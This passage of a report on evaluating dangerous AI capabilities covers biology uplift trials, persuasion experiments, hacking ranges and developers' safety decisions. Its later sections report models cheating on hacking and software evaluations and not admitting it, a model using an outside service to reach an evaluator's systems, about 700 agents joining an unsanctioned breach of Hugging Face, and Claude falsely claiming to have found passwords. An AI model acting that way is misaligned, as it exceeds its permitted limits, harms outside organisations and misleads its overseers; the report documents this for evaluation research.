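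Beginners found the other core tasks much harder, and fewer than one in five people in either group completed the cloning task or produced the virus. Someone who emphasises expert judgement could reasonably say that beginners learned the manual techniques but got stuck working out why something had failed. Jia and colleagues could reply that eight weeks was too short, since a determined person could spend a year on the work. The sessions totalled 156 hours, about four weeks of full-time work, and participants also had to find out what the tasks involved.

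The recount of the cloning task makes the simplest form of both positions harder to defend. Many people who seemed to lack practical skill had chosen the wrong DNA, a mistake a better model could help them avoid. But 17 people with a workable plan still failed.

Much of the disagreement is about whether the dangerous route resembles the trial. If that route consists of well-documented steps with familiar problems, a patient beginner might learn enough, and a model that recognises those problems would shorten the process. If failures are often new, the beginner needs judgement that takes years to acquire. The trial can't settle this because it used a harmless virus, which Active Site says experts generally consider simpler to build than influenza. Jia and colleagues' case therefore depends more on their claim about the simplest route than on their evidence that students can learn to use a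 pipette.

### Why a trial with beginners may miss expert uplift

Hong and colleagues conclude that written tests may exaggerate how much models help untrained people, and that their own trial may understate what more proficient users could achieve. These conclusions are compatible because they concern different groups. A high virology score can be a poor guide to what a beginner will do with a model next month and still be a better guide to what a trained biologist could do with it.

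An expert can notice when a model's suggestion makes no sense, describe a problem precisely and carry out correct advice. Suppose, for illustration, that a model gives correct advice on 60% of difficult steps. A beginner who follows all of it succeeds on at most 60% of those steps, while an expert who catches and corrects three quarters of the mistakes succeeds on up to 90%.

The beginner may still gain more from the model. If the expert would have succeeded on 80% of the steps alone and the beginner on 30%, the model adds 10 percentage points for the expert and 30 for the beginner, though the expert remains more capable. A safety evaluation that reports only this uplift could miss the danger from a skilled person who needs help with one difficult step.

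Righetti similarly points out in an essay for METR that a trial measures a model's ability and its users' skill together, and that many participants may be slow to learn how best to use the model. It could also take other developers months to build tools that make the model more useful. He doesn't claim that trials necessarily underestimate real danger, and he still thinks Active Site's results show that the risk from the models of the time was lower than most experts had believed. But he warns against relying on a single trial, particularly one that tests only whether beginners can do basic laboratory work.

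Such trials are also slow. Active Site's trial took a team of four more than a year to prepare and run, and companies released four new leading models during the eight weeks in the laboratory. Money was less of a problem, as the trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Righetti wants regular trials to check whether quicker tests are still a useful guide.

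He also wants researchers to start developing trials with experts, which nobody appears to have run in a wet lab. Experts are harder to recruit than students, and the work would need closer oversight. Choosing a suitable task is also difficult. If experts nearly always complete an established protocol without help, a model has little room to improve their success rate, though it might save them time. A new research problem leaves more room for improvement, but the evaluators may not know what a correct solution looks like and might have to run their own experiments to find out whether a team has succeeded.

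## Experiments on persuasion with human audiences

Persuasion trials are much easier to run than laboratory trials. Participants need only a computer and about ten minutes, and researchers can recruit thousands through paid survey websites. But no program can check whether a person has been persuaded, so researchers have to survey participants or give them a chance to act, for example by donating money.

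### Why a persuasion test needs so many people

In a typical experiment, participants rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talk to a model that argues for the statement, and then rate their agreement again. A control group has a neutral conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings afterwards, in percentage points.

A single participant's change of mind is weak evidence, because people's answers vary for reasons unrelated to the conversation. Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points after allowing for each person's starting view. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d points between two prompts, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about this many people for each prompt:

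n = 15.7 × 20² ÷ d²

Detecting a two-point difference takes about 1,570 people per prompt, so comparing 20 prompts would take more than 31,000. Evaluators could try 20 prompts on a hacking exercise using only some computing time. In a persuasion experiment, they also can't test a second prompt on the same person and issue, because the first conversation may already have changed that person's mind.

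Some evaluators avoid the expense of human trials by using language models as the audience. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) includes a test in which one model tried to change another's vote on a proposal, and nearly every model tested succeeded more than half the time. Such tests are quick to repeat, but a model may change its answer much more or less easily than a person would.

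Another shortcut is to ask people how persuasive a message seems. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) criticise OpenAI for relying mainly on such ratings when it classed its o1 model as a medium persuasion risk. They cite earlier research in which these ratings rarely matched a message's actual effect, so the ratings could understate or overstate the risk.

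### How much better elicitation adds

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested elicitation on a scale few evaluators could afford. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

The researchers compared eight prompts. One simply told the model to be as persuasive as possible, and others told it to use a particular technique, such as telling stories or appealing to the participant's moral values. The prompt that told the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinion by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the simple prompt.

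The researchers also trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. It learned from 56,283 conversations in which they had measured how much the participant's opinion changed. In new conversations, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the reward model selected the one it predicted would be most persuasive.

| Change | Extra shift in opinion (percentage points) |
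|---|---|
| Prompt to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Reward model, with open Llama models | 2.32 |
| Reward model, with leading commercial models | 0.63 |
| Training on earlier successful conversations | 0.26 (not statistically significant) |
| Information about the participant | 0.43 |

These results support the argument that scores are too low, because evaluators who used the simple prompt would have missed the improvement from a different instruction. The reward model also raised the smallest Llama model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model.

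The reward model improved the leading commercial models much less. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that those models' draft replies were too similar to give it much choice. The models may also have had less untapped persuasive ability. The researchers think their method understates what a reward model could do, because theirs chose only among replies to the same prompt.

To estimate the combined effect of all these changes, the researchers used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive. Those conversations shifted opinion by 15.9 points, about 1.7 times the 9.4-point shift in the average condition. Part of that gap comes from choosing better models rather than from elicitation.

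The feedback for the reward model came from ordinary people, so it was much easier to get than judgments from virologists. Still, at nine minutes each, 56,283 conversations would take more than 8,400 hours of participants' time, and a propagandist would need similar data to copy the method. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, doesn't let researchers share most transcripts from its later persuasion experiments, partly because someone could use transcripts labeled with their results to train a persuasive model.

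### Models against debaters and canvassers

In those later experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with skilled people. The team, mainly from the institute and the University of Oxford, arranged nearly 19,000 text conversations between October 2025 and May 2026 without telling participants whether they were talking to a person or a model. In the first three studies, the persuaders argued for one of ten British policy positions, and the models used the facts-and-evidence approach that had worked best in 2025.

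| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift in opinion (points) | Models' lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
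| Debaters who returned for coaching | About 8 more hours, with feedback and practice against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the issues themselves, and the best persuaders in most groups could win £1,000. In the first two studies, no individual human persuader had a higher estimated effect than the models' average.

The models averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of factual claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

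This may explain why Chen and colleagues found no advantage for chatbots in 2025. In their experiments with 10,417 people, conversations with Claude models changed opinions about as much as a video of a human advocate or a campaign advertisement. The researchers prompted the models to listen, show compassion and build rapport, and the typical chatbot wrote fewer than 300 words in the whole conversation, about as much as the 2026 models wrote in each reply. In the 2025 prompt comparison, models told to begin by drawing out the participant's views did worse than models simply told to be persuasive. Chen and colleagues' chatbots were also older, but poor elicitation could account for part of the difference.

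A model that persuades people by writing a lot needs them to keep reading. Participants earned about £12 an hour to stay in a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, but someone who gets an unexpected political message on their phone may stop reading after the first sentence.

### Donations and signatures

Participants can tell a researcher that they have changed their minds without giving anything up, and some may say so to be agreeable. In their fourth study, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore gave each participant a £1 bonus and the chance to donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a company that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023.

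Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6p and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3p. The model's effect was more than three times as large, but this ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be between 1.5p and 11.6p. The 14.7p difference between the two effects is more certain, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.3p to 18.1p.

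The donations show that a conversation with a model can change what people do at some cost to themselves, which a survey can't show, but not that people would give up a large sum of their own or act against their interests. The canvassers also worked by text, which may not suit people used to talking to donors.

Opinion surveys can also lead evaluators to choose the wrong way to elicit persuasion from models. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The second study compared eight strategies. Supplying information about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at producing signatures, adding 16.2 points, while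 a strategy that combined several techniques added 23.7.

An evaluator who chose a prompt by its survey results could therefore have missed about a third of the effect on signatures. The conversations produced extra signatures mainly among people who already supported the cause, but changed opinions mainly among people who didn't. The researchers checked whether supporters' opinions had no room to rise on the scale, and found that this didn't explain the difference. So an opinion survey can miss a model's effect on people who already agree but haven't acted, even when it measures opinions perfectly.

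Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation between effects on opinions and effects on signatures, either across 15 combinations of model and conversation type or across the eight strategies. Both comparisons are imprecise. With only eight strategies, the observed correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true value from about −0.6 to 0.8. The results are a good reason to measure actions directly, but they don't prove that opinions and actions are unrelated.

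### How quickly the effects fade

In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Chen and colleagues found a similar decline on one immigration question, from about 13 points just after the conversation to about 5 points five weeks later.

The longest follow-up was in September 2026, when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again. In the opinion studies, 2,782 people rated the same issues, typically ten months after the conversation. The models' effect on this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

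The decline seems to slow over time. If an effect lost 60% of its size every month, about a hundredth of 1% would remain after ten months, but about 15% of the models' effect remained. The comparison is rough because the one-month and ten-month results come from different models and participants. It suggests most of the change disappears quickly, while a small part can last for months.

The researchers gave participants from the donation study another £1 about four and a half months after their conversation. People who had talked to the model no longer gave detectably more than the control group. Repeated conversations might sustain an effect or add to it, but these experiments didn't test that.

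### Finding an audience outside the experiment

Participants in a persuasion experiment have already agreed to talk. To find out how hard it is to get other people to talk, Chen and colleagues bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat with their model. One version offered $1 for taking part. Of the 8,253 people who saw that version, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the model.

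If an advertisement got the same response today, and the people who replied changed their minds as much as participants in the 2026 experiments, the average shift among everyone who saw it would be about 0.11 points just after the conversations and less than 0.02 points after ten months. The original result was 12.9 points.

Chen and colleagues estimate that a chatbot would cost between $48 and $74 for each person it persuaded, compared with $100 for ordinary political advertising. The calculation divides the cost of one conversation or advertisement view by its lasting effect:

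- **Chatbot:** $3.68 ÷ 0.05 ≈ $74, using unpaid recruitment through Meta
- **Advertising:** $0.05 ÷ 0.0005 = $100

Both calculations start from a lasting effect of 5 percentage points in the survey. The chatbot looks cheaper because Chen and colleagues assume that it keeps all of this effect in real conditions, while advertising keeps only 1%. They took the 1% from the most pessimistic of 12 academics and campaign practitioners they consulted. The median answer was 14%, which would lower the cost of advertising to about $7 per person. Chatbots would then be much more expensive, even if they lost none of their effect outside the survey.

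Some difference in transfer is reasonable, since a person who chooses to answer a chatbot is probably paying more attention than someone waiting for an advertisement to end. But Chen and colleagues noticed that paid survey participants seemed more willing to engage than people who came through Meta. Their estimate can't establish which method is cheaper, but it shows that reaching people can matter more than how persuasive the model is.

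People also hear from the other side in a real campaign, whereas each persuader in these experiments argued for a single position. Rand, Pennycook and colleagues tested chatbots during three national elections, when many participants would already have heard a lot about the candidates. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports that a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* gives about 2.3 points for the same group. Either shift is much smaller than those on policy issues, and Science News adds that the chatbots seldom changed how people planned to vote. Competing messages may explain the smaller effect, but people may also hold firmer views about candidates than about policies.

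In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), Nyhan, Pan and colleagues argue that exposure will remain a limit because most people will continue to see little political news, and that lasting changes in public opinion will be hard to produce even with widespread use of AI.

Wisconsin Public Radio reports that two organisations used an AI assistant to text voters they had identified as undecided before Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court election. The candidate they supported won, but we can't tell from her victory alone whether the messages changed any votes. A campaign could find out by randomly choosing which voters to text, then comparing their turnout or survey answers with those of voters it didn't text. The result would reflect the combined effect of whether voters saw the messages, whether they paid attention, and what competing messages they encountered.

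### Attitude change and harm

These results suggest that scores from paid conversations overstate lasting changes in public opinion. The best combination of model, prompt and training was about 1.7 times as persuasive as the average one, but the effect shrank almost sevenfold in ten months. Low exposure reduces it much further. Better elicitation would have to make models far more persuasive than any in these experiments to offset those losses.

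Exposure is a much smaller obstacle for a company whose chatbot people already use. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week. A developer, or someone who secretly altered its model, could repeatedly influence users during conversations the users had started, so the Meta advertisements are a poor guide to that risk. A small lasting effect could also decide a close election if it reached enough people.

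Some kinds of harm don't require a lasting change of mind. A fraud victim only has to be convinced until the payment goes through. In the donation study, the effect on new donations had disappeared within months, but the charity still had the money from the first conversation. The fading of persuasive effects is therefore a good reason to discount a persuasion score for political opinion, but a much weaker reason to discount one for fraud.

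A modest average effect also doesn't rule out rare but serious cases. Suppose a manipulative conversation leads one person in a thousand to do something dangerous. Researchers would need about 3,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case, and they couldn't ethically let the person go through with it. Experiments with small donations and opinion questions provide little evidence about how often this would happen.

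An opinion score also doesn't measure whether people have been misled. In the most persuasive conversations from 2025, about 30% of the models' factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. Telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive, so the errors may have been a side effect of making more claims. In the 2026 experiments, participants' sense that a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false. Two models could therefore get the same score while leaving people with very different numbers of false beliefs.

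## Computer security, where success can be checked by program

Hacking tests are much easier to repeat than persuasion experiments, because a program can grade every attempt. But evaluators can miss ability even when they can check a model's work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has found a lot of missed ability in hacking tests just by letting models work for longer.

### How a program grades an attack

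AISI uses two kinds of hacking test. Its narrow tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, which a program marks as passed or failed. Its cyber ranges are simulated networks, where the model has to carry out a whole attack. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. A program records how many steps the model completes (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*).

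In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's new model was the first to finish The Last Ones. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A pass-or-fail grade would have given Opus 4.6 a zero, the same as a model that got stuck at the start.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. No model had previously completed Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), sceptics who think Anthropic exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview have pointed out that GPT-5.5 matches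 it on a range of hacking benchmarks.

Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally capable, the newer one would still, by chance, do better by at least this much about 18% of the time. The result on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely.

As in the earlier 20-step example, small gains at each step compound. Raising the success rate, counting retries, at each of the 32 steps from 96.3% to 98.4% would double the completion rate from 30% to 60%.

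AISI also tracks how long a hacking task the best models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above even that faster trend. AISI doesn't know whether they mark a new trend or a single jump.

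The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. The measurement is much weaker for the newest models, because only six tasks take a human eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI also timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest.

### What a larger budget adds

AISI made those trend estimates with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, so the limit controls how long the model can work. A fixed limit makes models comparable over time but also lowers their scores. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the best models completed tasks about 2 hours long 80% of the time under this limit, and tasks 14 hours long at the same rate when the limit was raised to 50 million. No model finished The Last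 Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens.

The token limit also affects how fast progress appears to be, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. Over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with a limit of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A change of that size would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9 months.

The extra tokens are cheap compared with a laboratory trial. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports an average cost of around $10 for a run with the 50-million-token limit, and a highest cost below $60. At the average cost, five runs at each of the 71 tasks that McFadyen and colleagues used would cost about $3,600. But each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so repeating the gain between 2.5 million and 50 million tokens would take a budget of a billion.

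Evaluators can therefore miss a lot of ability even with a nearly perfect grader. In this case, they can at least tell that the score is too low, because the success rate is still climbing when the tokens run out, and they can run more attempts. McFadyen and colleagues found this pattern in all ten models they examined on capture-the-flag tasks.

AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code. McFadyen and colleagues tested a similar idea on five benchmarks outside security. They let models submit answers repeatedly and told them either each answer's score or only that it had been saved.

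| Benchmark | Usual and extended budget (tokens) | Gain with feedback | Gain without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million → 10 million | 11.9 | 11.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 64,000 → 5 million | 15.5 | 8.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.2 | 1.3 |
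| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Gains are in points on each benchmark's scale. The last two gains are small partly because the usual budgets were already large. Outside feedback made almost no difference on FrontierMath, where models could test their ideas with code, but it nearly doubled the gain on Humanity's Last Exam, where they had no tools. These results fit the argument that evaluators miss more ability when nobody can check the answers.

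AISI attributes the flat scores on HealthBench to a lack of feedback, but models that received a score after every answer still gained only half a point from using 600 times as many tokens. The models may already have been near the limit of their ability, or the grader, an old model called GPT-4o-mini, may not have recognised better answers. Either explanation could also apply to a flat curve in biology.

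The gains without feedback are also larger than a user with no answer key would see, because McFadyen and colleagues gave a model credit if any of its answers was right.

### Practice networks and defended ones

AISI's ranges are easier to attack than real companies' networks because the model starts with access to the network, nobody is watching for intruders, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore says it can't be sure that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

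Defenders could greatly reduce the completion rate. Suppose each of the 32 steps has a 5% chance of alerting a security team that stops the attack. Only 19% of attempts would go unnoticed (0.95³²), so a completion rate of 60% would fall to about 12%. With a 1% chance per step, it would fall only to 43%. Nobody has published the actual chance of detection per step for these models, and it would vary from company to company.

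Even a 12% success rate could be enough for a criminal who doesn't care which company is the victim. Twenty independent attempts at that rate would have a more than 90% chance of at least one success. A spy who needs to get into one particular ministry can't switch to an easier target, so the same score implies a different level of risk for each attacker.

*AgentCyberRange* (2026), which tested AI systems on an openly available set of simulated networks, found that they were "not yet reliable end-to-end attackers", although they completed a fair share of the tasks, including some that required moving deeper into a network. This is a more cautious conclusion than AISI's best results might suggest. It dates from June, before GPT-6 Astra, the first model that OpenAI placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity.

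### From chatbots to agents

In the biology studies, novices using models achieved much less than the models could alone. RAND found a similar gap in hacking, but it closed within a year. In its original study, people had eight hours to attempt capture-the-flag exercises with the help of chatbots from August 2025. RAND found no statistically significant uplift, and participants almost never solved the harder exercises.

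*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, an agent that can run commands itself, on the same exercises. With models available in April 2026, the agent solved every exercise in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and people stepped in only when a process got stuck.

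The models were newer and the agent did work that participants had done by hand, so the comparison can't show how much each change contributed. It does show how a finding of low transfer can go out of date. An agent that acts and immediately sees whether the action worked needs little skill from its user. A novice in a laboratory would still have to do the physical work, unless machines did it.

Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model build on progress that another model had made on a target. They treat this as a warning about systems that owners have only partly repaired after an attack. It is also a problem for testing, because a program that checks only for the flag would give the second model full credit even though the first had done part of the work.

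### Code that passes the tests

A break-in is close to what an attacker wants. In ordinary software work, the gap between passing an automatic test and getting the desired result is wider. METR (2026) measured this gap in March by having four maintainers, who decide which changes go into a software project, review 296 AI-written patches. The patches were for problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that grades patches with automatic tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each one.

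The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. This estimate is adjusted for their strictness, since they accepted only 68% of the human patches that the projects had adopted. On average, the automatic pass rate was 24 percentage points above the maintainers' acceptance rate.

The score overstated how useful the patches were, but METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of better work. Each model had one attempt, while a human developer would normally revise a patch after a reviewer's comments. With more elicitation, the models might have produced acceptable patches. Automatic tests also reject some correct code. One reason, according to OpenAI, is that programmers often write tests to confirm one particular change.

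The gap is probably smaller in hacking, because an attacker can use badly styled code if it works. Maintainers rejected some patches because they failed to fix the problem or broke other code, but they rejected others for poor style or for ignoring a project's conventions.

An earlier METR trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), found that developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Yet the best models in early 2025 could solve 40% to 52% of the problems in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

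That result is now out of date. Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the trial with newer tools and 57 developers. Those who had taken part before finished 18% faster with AI, and new recruits 4% faster, though both confidence intervals included no change. METR thinks the true improvement was larger, because some developers refused to take part rather than work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. METR calls the method unreliable in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). A trial in realistic conditions can therefore understate a model's effect, just as a benchmark can overstate it.

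More recent evidence still shows a difference between tasks that a program can grade and tasks that need judgement. In November, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff to score, and the staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

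Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further and argues that mechanically graded benchmarks have badly misled forecasters. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google showing that the tasks models could handle in real work were far shorter than the forecasts implied. At OpenAI, the length of those tasks also grew much more slowly between June and October. His evidence covers research and office work, with less from Anthropic, which publishes less detail. This evidence is a good reason to doubt that a model that hacks well will also plan a campaign or choose a target well, but a weak reason to doubt the hacking score itself.

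### When the grader is in doubt

A program can confirm that a model found the flag in a hacking exercise, but not how. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat on these exercises by going outside the task or breaking its rules. AISI's staff therefore read the records of each evaluation before publishing a score. That review takes time, and the need for it makes the domain less checkable than it first appears.

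Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. When AISI asked, models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. In one exercise that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model used an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's systems. The attempt caused no damage, but AISI says it could have worked against less secure systems.

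METR ran into a more serious version of this problem in June, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same tools, and METR (2026) got three very different estimates depending on how it counted the attempts that involved cheating.

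| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest estimate puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. The highest estimate is at least 24 times as long as the lowest. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks.

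METR considered none of the figures robust, even though automatic grading had produced a clear result for every attempt. It concluded that the model was probably not far beyond its rivals, but based that judgement on indirect evidence from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI.

Whether to count cheating as failure also depends on the purpose of the test. A model that gets the answer by exploiting a flaw in the test environment hasn't shown that it can write the software, but it may well have shown that it can find and exploit a flaw, which is what a hacking evaluation is meant to detect. METR's usual rule of counting cheating as failure is sensible for measuring software skill, but evaluators who applied it to hacking without looking at the failures could miss relevant ability.

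### Attacks on real organisations

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, during one of OpenAI's hacking evaluations, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, apparently referring to this attack, cites a multi-day intrusion by a swarm of agents as evidence that models can now chain single tasks into full operations.

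Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that three of its models had breached three organisations during evaluations it had set up incorrectly. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the evaluations back to April. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

People have also used models to attack organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude against about 30 targets and got into a small number of them. Anthropic believed the group was working for the Chinese state. Claude sometimes claimed to have found working passwords or secret information when it hadn't, so the attackers had to check its results.

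These cases rule out the idea that hacking ability disappears outside a practice network. Nobody had weakened the victims' defences for a test, and models still got in. They say much less about how often an attack would succeed. The number of breaches that become public depends on three quantities, and outsiders usually know none of them:

Known breaches = attempts × success rate × share that someone discovers and discloses

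Four known breaches could come from 40 attempts with a 10% success rate if every breach became public, or from 4,000 attempts with a 1% success rate if only one breach in ten did. The espionage campaign is unusual because its approximate number of targets is known, but a skilled group chose those targets and helped with the attacks. Its success rate would be a poor estimate of how often a novice, or a model working alone, would succeed.

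Some kinds of incident are also more likely to come to light than others. A developer can search the records of its own evaluations and of customers who use its service, but it has no records of what people do with an open-weight model on their own computers. AISI found that one such model trailed the best closed models by four to seven months in hacking, so attackers don't have to wait long for a model of similar ability whose use no developer can monitor. Failed attacks may also leave no trace that anyone recognises as the work of a model.

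The Hugging Face attack is also a poor guide to what an ordinary criminal could do, since few criminals could run 1,200 agents on a leading model. It is better evidence about accidents at companies that can run that many. Developers could make such incidents much more informative by publishing how many times their agents tried to go beyond an evaluation's limits, including failed attempts.

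## What developers decided when the evidence was unclear

Developers made some of their biggest safety decisions before the best evidence existed. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger safeguards in May 2025, the month before Active Site's novices started laboratory work. OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent in July, while the novices were still working there. In computer security, OpenAI replaced an uncertain verdict on GPT-6 Astra with a firm one in 25 days.

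| Date | Model and domain | What the developer concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4, weapons | Could not clearly rule out the risk | Added stronger safeguards provisionally |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent, biology and chemistry | Might help a novice cause severe harm | Treated the model as High |
| 7 August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, hacking | Could not rule out Critical | Paused internal work that did not meet stricter controls |
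| 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, hacking | Critical | Planned a release with limits on advanced hacking |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, hacking and biology | Critical in hacking, High in biology | Released it with tighter access to the least restricted versions |

### Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, links a model's capabilities to numbered sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASL). Until May 2025, Anthropic released every model under ASL-2. ASL-3 is meant for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons and use them. The policy also requires ASL-3 if Anthropic has not yet determined that a model is "sufficiently far below" that threshold.

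Under that second condition, Anthropic needs enough evidence to call a model safe, even if nothing proves the model is dangerous. Biology tests seldom provide that evidence once scores are high. Anthropic had been able to call its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, safe. In a passage that Ho and Berg quote, it cited Opus 4's improvements in CBRN-related knowledge and concluded that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible".

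Anthropic said it applied the ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 as a precaution, without having determined whether the model needed them. But as Anthropic describes its policy, a model in that position must have the protections, so the decision looks more like following the rule than going beyond it. One commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, was unsure how Anthropic distinguished a model that had reached ASL-3 from one it was treating as if it had.

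Under ASL-3, Anthropic added classifiers to prevent misuse by blocking a narrow class of weapons-related questions and answers. It also introduced more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights, mainly by criminals and other non-state attackers. These include limits on how fast data can leave the systems that store the weights. Because the weights are such large files, the limits should give Anthropic time to notice someone copying them.

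The classifiers target extended help with a whole weapons project, not single facts that anyone can look up. About 40% of Anthropic's biology tests at the time were sets of separate questions, so a large part of the evidence was about something narrower than the misuse the safeguards were designed to stop.

Anthropic was able to apply AI Safety Level 3 protections to Opus 4 before it was sure the model required them because it had started early. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided to put the protections in place when Sonnet 3.7 still didn't require them, because it expected that a later model might. It may remove or adjust the safeguards if it concludes that Opus 4 has not passed the threshold. Until then, the classifiers will mistakenly block some legitimate questions.

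### Whether the precaution was justified

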